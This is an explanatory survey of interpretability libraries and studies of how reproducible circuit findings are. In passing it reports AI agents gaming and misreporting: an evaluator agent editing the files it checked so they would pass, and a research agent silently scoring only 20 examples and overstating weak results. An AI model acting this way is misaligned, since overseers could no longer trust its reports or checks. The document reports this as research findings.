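The way a token's scores are merged can change which token appears most important. Until version 0.3.3, released in January 2023, Inseq added up the scores by default and then rescaled the results. According to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of inseq*, that version switched gradient methods to the L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares), with the results scaled to add up to 1.

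Suppose token A has scores of 3 and −4, and token B has scores of 1 and 1:

| Default | Token A | Token B |
|---|---|---|
| Before 0.3.3 | −0.45 | 0.89 |
| From 0.3.3 | 0.78 | 0.22 |

The old default makes B look more important than A, and the new default reverses the order. The new scores also can't be negative, so they no longer show whether a token counted for or against the output.

Inseq saves its results as JSON, with metadata about how it produced them. If the file contains the unmerged scores, another group can try a different merging method without running the model. Inseq's *divemt_attributions* (2023) is a public collection of such scores for translations into several languages, including Italian, Arabic and Dutch. With such a file, readers can check a chart or a statistic, but they need the model and the original settings to check the scores themselves.

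### Gender bias and factual knowledge in Inseq

Sarti and colleagues tested Inseq on gender bias in Turkish-to-English translation. Turkish uses the pronoun "o" for "he", "she" and "it". The researchers put 49 occupations into the sentence "O bir ..." ("He/She is a ..."), and the translation model chose "she" only five times.

They then asked whether the model's behaviour tracked the share of women in each occupation in US labour statistics. They measured this with Kendall's τ, which runs from −1 (opposite rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The probability of the chosen pronoun was unrelated to how far an occupation was from an even gender split (τ = 0.01). When they compared "he" with "she", the model's preference for "he" was weaker in occupations with a larger share of women (τ = −0.44).

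The attribution scores were less clear. With two simple gradient methods, the occupation word mattered more for "he" or "she" in occupations with a greater gender imbalance (τ = 0.25 and 0.22). Integrated gradients, a third method that combines gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, showed no significant relationship (τ = 0.09). In the direct comparison, the two simple methods showed a relationship between the share of women and the pronoun's score, but not the occupation's. The strongest evidence of stereotyping came from output probabilities, which can be measured without an attribution method.

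The second study revisited factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For 1,000 factual statements, Sarti and colleagues compared a correct answer with a wrong one, such as "Paris" with "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower. They multiplied each internal activation by the gradient of the difference in probability between the two answers. The results closely matched the pattern Meng and colleagues had found, including the early peak at the last token of the subject.

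This method is close to attribution patching but has no source run. Setting the source activation to zero in the attribution patching formula gives the same product with the opposite sign, so the score estimates what the model would lose if a researcher zeroed the activation. Sarti and colleagues say the method needs only one forward and one backward pass, although their sample code repeats the calculation for each of the 48 layers. They also say it lacks the causal guarantees of patching. The agreement with Meng and colleagues is still useful evidence, because the result comes from a different method and from many more prompts than pyvene's single example.

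Inseq makes it easy to compare attribution methods but has no built-in test for which one best reflects how the model works. Sarti and colleagues advise against using its explanations in high-risk settings.

### Exploring a model in LIT

*The Language Interpretability Tool* (Tenney, Wexler and colleagues, 2020) describes LIT, which is designed for researchers who don't yet know what they are looking for. A researcher loads one or more models and a dataset, then works in a browser window with linked panels. Selecting a group of examples in one panel updates the accuracy figures in another. LIT can also show a salience map, which colours each token by its feature attribution score.

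In LIT, a researcher can edit a sentence and immediately see the new prediction, or have the tool generate variations by substituting words or translating the sentence into another language and back. A side-by-side view compares two models on one example, or one model on two examples.

In one case study, a sentiment classifier correctly judged all 56 film reviews containing the word "not" in a test set. Tenney and colleagues then examined one of them, "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." The salience map highlighted "not" and "ultimate". Removing "not" made the prediction strongly positive, and changing "ultimate" to "worst" made it mildly positive.

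Such edits are causal tests, but they change the model's input rather than its activations. They can show that the word "not" affects the prediction without showing which layer or attention head is responsible. LIT displays some internal values, such as attention patterns, but Tenney and colleagues say that techniques that manipulate parts of a model need extra code. For activation patching, one of the other libraries is a better choice.

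### Rerunning a finding from LIT

A typical LIT experiment begins with a short Python script that loads the models and data. The script can restore this starting point, but not the selections and edits the researcher later makes in the browser. LIT can save a selection under a name and records which example each new one came from. To let others rerun the film-review test, the researcher would still need to share the model, the edited sentences and the predictions.

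An analysis is easier to rerun if a rule defines its examples. In another case study, Tenney and colleagues tested whether a model could tell whom a pronoun referred to. They selected examples with occupations in which fewer than 25% of workers were women. When the pronoun referred to the person in that occupation, the model was right 83% of the time for male pronouns and 37.5% for female ones. Another group can apply the same rule to the same public dataset without opening LIT.

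A third case is harder to repeat. A summarisation model produced the false claim that a former captain had replaced a cricket captain. LIT searched the training data for the 25 most similar examples, which contained "captain" 34 times and "former" 16 times. Tenney and colleagues took this as a sign that the training data had made the mistake more likely. Repeating the search would require the same index of the training data, and testing the explanation would mean changing that data and retraining the model.

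LIT's components also work outside the browser, so a researcher who finds a pattern on screen can write a script that applies the same analysis to every relevant example. For the film reviews, the script could remove "not" from all 56 sentences and count how many predictions change. Others could rerun the script, and the count would show whether the chosen sentence was typical.

### Current versions and use

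As of November 2026, the latest pyvene release on PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, was version 0.1.8 from May 26, 2025, although Stanford NLP's *A Library for Understanding and Improving PyTorch Models via Interventions* described the library as under active development. pyvene can run experiments on NDIF.

In April 2025, ecosyste.ms' *pyvene* page listed 732 GitHub stars, 2,079 downloads in the previous month and one dependent package. Stanford's PyReFT, which adapts models by training interventions on their activations, uses pyvene as its "backbone", according to the release notes on Safety's *Pyreft* page.

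Inseq went almost two years without a release before version 0.7.0 came out on February 2, 2026. The current version, 0.7.1, followed on March 6, according to the *inseq* page on piwheels. Inseq's own list of research includes 19 publications besides the original paper, on subjects from machine translation to chemical reactions. The project asks researchers to name the exact release they used.

LIT now stands for Learning Interpretability Tool. According to *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, by PAIR, the Google research group that makes LIT, the software supports images and tables as well as text, and a small team is still developing it. Version 1.1.1, available by June 2024, extended its salience maps for generated text to more language models, including Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral.

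## Why shared code does not make a finding robust

Shared libraries help researchers avoid many coding mistakes and make experiments easier to rerun, which should make mechanistic interpretability more rigorous. Studies from 2026 show how far these benefits extend when a second group uses the same code, writes its own implementation, or makes different but equally defensible choices.

### Rerunning the same code

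*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 pieces of interpretability research, each with a write-up, code and data. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten replicating published work and ten answering open-ended questions, such as how a model recognises sarcasm. The other ten were repositories by human researchers.

MechEvalAgent, an AI evaluator built on Anthropic's Claude Code, worked through a checklist for each piece of research. It ran the code, then repeated the experiment in a fresh session without seeing the report. Human experts who used the same checklist agreed with it more than 80% of the time. When the evaluator could not run code, agreement fell to about 45%. The experts were three of the paper's authors, and each piece was checked by only one of them.

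More than 90% of the pieces had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had a coherence failure, such as a conclusion that the results did not support. The first figure does not mean that nine in ten results failed to recur, because the evaluator checked each item three times and failed it if any one check failed. The checklist also penalised redundant code and blocks that raised an error, even though the research agents often fixed such errors in the next block.

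A good library could prevent some of these failures, including incompatible versions and arrays of the wrong shape. It would have helped less with an agent's study of how GPT-2 predicts acronyms. The agent reported a score of 0.66 for the correlation between its circuit's logits and the full model's, but MechEvalAgent got 0.72. The agent had scored only the first 20 examples without saying so, while MechEvalAgent followed the stated instructions and used the whole dataset. The human expert missed the discrepancy. A tested metric function would also have returned 0.66 if the agent had given it only those 20 examples.

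The human repositories also had problems. One lacked the code for two experiments in its paper, and another contained a notebook that would not open.

### A new implementation of a known circuit

*MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) introduces Murano, which runs an experiment as a series of steps, such as recording activations, patching them and computing a metric. Each step declares the results it needs and those it produces. Before running a step, Murano checks that the step's inputs exist and have the declared type. Murano accesses the model through nnterp and nnsight.

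The authors first tried it on indirect object identification, one of the most studied tasks in the field. GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues had traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 attention heads, including:

- name-mover heads, which attend to "Mary" and raise its logit;
- negative name-mover heads, which lower it;
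- S-inhibition heads, which steer the name movers away from "John", the repeated subject.

Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced each head's output at the last token with its output on an altered prompt and measured the change in the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". Of the 144 heads, the three published name movers caused the three largest drops, and the two published negative heads caused the two largest rises.

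The S-inhibition result was only partly reproduced. An attention head weights each position it can attend to by comparing that position's key with a query from the current position, and S-inhibition heads are supposed to alter the name movers' queries. Patching the path from the S-inhibition heads to these queries lowered the logit difference for two name movers, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the normal and altered prompts, but raised it by 4.9% for the third.

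Ablating all three name movers improved the logit difference only slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520, so the test does not show that the model needs these heads.

The Murano paper does not explain this, but other heads may have compensated. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured the contributions of other heads after the name movers were removed. One backup head's contribution to the logit difference rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A negative head, which normally lowers the difference by 1.25, raised it by 0.27. That study replaced activations with those from a prompt containing no repeated name, whereas Murano used averages, so the figures are only a guide to what happened in Murano's test.

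Compensation could also explain why the name movers stood out when Murano patched heads one at a time. Murano held the other heads' outputs fixed, so they could not compensate. Vaidvanathan and colleagues let those outputs change, and found that the ranking depended on the direction of the patch. When they copied the activation of one name mover, L9H9 (layer 9, head 9), from the normal prompt into the altered one, the logit difference rose by 2.58, the most of any head. When they patched in the other direction, it fell by only 0.29, and L9H9 ranked 12th. A library can offer both tests, but a researcher who runs only one may misjudge how important a head is.

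Murano's second replication repeated work by Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark on Llama-2-13B. They had subtracted the model's average activation on false statements from its average on true ones to obtain a "truth direction". Adding this direction while the model judged false statements closed 0.88 of the gap between its scores for true and false statements, compared with 0.85 in the original. Subtracting it while the model judged true statements closed 0.98 of the gap, compared with 0.97. The accuracy of probes trained on the same activations matched less closely, differing by 10.5 percentage points in the worst of 24 comparisons.

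These replications are useful, but Bayat Makou and colleagues state that their case studies do not directly evaluate reproducibility. Each used fixed prompts and settings. An undetected error in nnsight or nnterp could also affect every experiment that uses Murano, so replicating a finding with an unrelated library would be a stronger check.

Agreement with a published result is weaker evidence when an AI agent does the replication, because the agent may already have the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports signs that Claude Opus 4.1 had memorised at least one of six published circuit analyses. In Bai and colleagues' sample, an agent replicating the indirect-object study wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance.

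The published answer may also be doubtful. Haklay and colleagues tested a head in the model Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head". In ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

### How much circuits vary

Automated circuit discovery usually scores every connection between components with a form of attribution patching, averages the scores over many prompts, and keeps the highest-scoring connections. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuits change. They used three tasks and three models, and measured the overlap between two circuits as

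overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Researchers first drew 100 new datasets by resampling the original prompts, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. The average overlap between circuits was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections with that overlap would have about 72 in common. Overlap was higher with new prompts from the same source (0.790) and with paraphrased prompts (0.799).

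Changing the method could have a much larger effect. In one task, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had to complete a year so that it was later than the one in the prompt. One configuration found a circuit of 28 connections and another found one of 10. They shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. But the two circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts, so a researcher could not choose which one to publish on accuracy alone.

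Some of the variation comes from the model itself. Even when Méloux and colleagues measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect typically varied across prompts by about half its average size. When they estimated the effects with gradients instead, the variation was often larger than the average effect.

They recommend that researchers resample their data at least 100 times and report the overlap. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8, a threshold that their own resampled circuits fall well below.

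### Thousands of analyses of one task

In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) asked whether two competent analysts would give the same account of a model. The question matters because the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Mahale revisited the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and varied seven choices, including the metric, the ablation method and the sample of prompts. Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale preregistered the analysis plan.

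The plan had 18,480 combinations, but one of the library's seven documented discovery methods crashed on the library's own standard task, which left 15,840. Of these, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the selection rule. A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers mattered most and how large the circuit was.

Pairs of analyses gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, given by 41.1% of analyses, was that the early layers were responsible, and the next most common, given by 28.5%, was that the late layers were. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was only 4%.

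| What Mahale held constant | Pairs that still gave different statements |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.2% |
| Sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Ablation method | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Circuit size, with size also removed from the statement | 27.1% |

The last row shows how much of the disagreement depends on circuit size. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections, and about 18% of all pairs compared one of the smallest with one of the largest. Such a pair cannot overlap by more than 0.1%, however good the method. The 27.1% is therefore a fairer measure of disagreement about where the behaviour happens. At equal sizes, the circuits were more consistent than random ones, so their agreement is not just chance.

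The circuits Mahale tested were not interchangeable, so it matters which one an analyst finds. Mahale checked which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given their accuracy.

The study covers one model and one task. It also gives every combination equal weight, although a careful analyst might reject some of them. Mahale registered a replication on Pythia-160M but had not run it by August 2026.

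### Which variation matters

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) replied to Méloux and colleagues in June, before Mahale's study appeared. They argue in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* that some of the variation is avoidable and some is harmless.

Some of the variation from resampling is avoidable. A common method calculates gradients at several steps between the two inputs and gives each the same weight. CEAP instead weights each gradient by how much the activation changes in that step. Across four samples of 1,000 prompts for each task, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another at least as much as the older method's did, and often more.

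They consider large differences in a circuit's score between prompts mostly harmless. The score divides the circuit's effect by the full model's effect, then measures how far the result is from 1. If the full model's effect on a prompt is 0.01 and the circuit's is 0.21, the ratio is 21 and the score is 20, although the two effects differ by only 0.2.

Rephrased prompts are harder to deal with. Wu, Tonin and Cevher found that GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M used different circuits for different sentence templates, sometimes with almost no overlap. They doubt that anyone can find a complete circuit for a task that can be phrased in countless ways. Méloux and colleagues reported a fairly high overlap of 0.799 for paraphrases, but they averaged scores over whole datasets, which can hide differences between templates.

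CEAP would probably do little to reduce the disagreement Mahale found. It mainly reduces variation between samples of prompts, and holding the sample constant lowered Mahale's figure by only 0.1 percentage points. The choice of metric mattered far more, and researchers would still have to make that choice with a more accurate scoring method.

### When the gradient estimate fails

Zhang and Wang (2026) show in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that attribution patching's linear estimate goes wrong mainly because of curvature in the network after the patched component. Correcting for the curvature of the component's own activation function made the estimates worse.

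Their method measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. For an activation that is a single number,

corrected estimate = change × gradient + ½ × change² × rate of change of the gradient

In the first section's example, the activation rose by 2, and the estimated effect was 2.4 when the true effect was 3. If the gradient grows by 0.25 for each unit of activation, the correction adds ½ × 2² × 0.25 = 0.5, which raises the estimate to 2.9. The correction takes one more backward pass per component.

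The reliability score is the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate, here 0.5 / 2.4 = 0.21. Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only components with high scores. In Pythia-410M, a cut-off of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. It flagged 40% of all components, and most of those were false alarms.

In GPT-2's indirect-object circuit, one head ranked 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching. Its reliability score was 1.32, and the correction raised its attribution-patching rank to 12th.

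The correction can also increase the error when the patch changes an activation a lot. On the indirect-object task in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error for the five most important components from 22% to 47%. Splitting the change into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18%.

Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of activation patching, which depends on the prompts, the metric and the direction of the patch.

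### What a library could check

Libraries could save the number of examples, the token positions, the metric and the software versions with every result. Pyvene's configurations omit several of these. Such a record would have revealed that the acronym study used 20 examples. Developers could also run every documented option on a standard task before each release, which would have caught the discovery method that crashed for Mahale.

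A library could also resample the prompts whenever it reports a circuit and print the average overlap between the resulting circuits. It could flag attribution scores that need checking with an exact patch, or run patches in both directions by default. Researchers could still ignore the warnings, but readers would know that the software had produced them.

If everyone uses a library's default metric, their results will agree more often, but nobody will learn whether the finding depends on that metric. A stability report should therefore include results from some alternatives to the default.

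### What reviewers have to judge

Someone still has to decide which alternatives are reasonable, whether the prompts represent the task, and whether the conclusion follows. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods made the results impossible to compare directly.

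Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, negative results and criticisms at any time, including results too small for a paper. Useful practices, such as testing a patching result on several sets of prompts, would develop into shared guidelines. The platform would also trace each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it, so that readers could see which other claims are in doubt if an experiment or assumption fails.

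AI evaluators could do some of the checking. MechEvalAgent usually took less than half an hour to check an agent's research and about an hour to check a human repository, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours. It found 51 problems that the experts missed, but missed 20 that they caught. In one of those 20, an agent presented an effect of 0.13 as an average across tasks when it came from a single task. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass.

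Lan and colleagues do not want their guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct, because passing it could create a false sense of rigour. Their platform would also need enough researchers to take part. They say nobody should rely on the system until the field has tested and refined it in practice.
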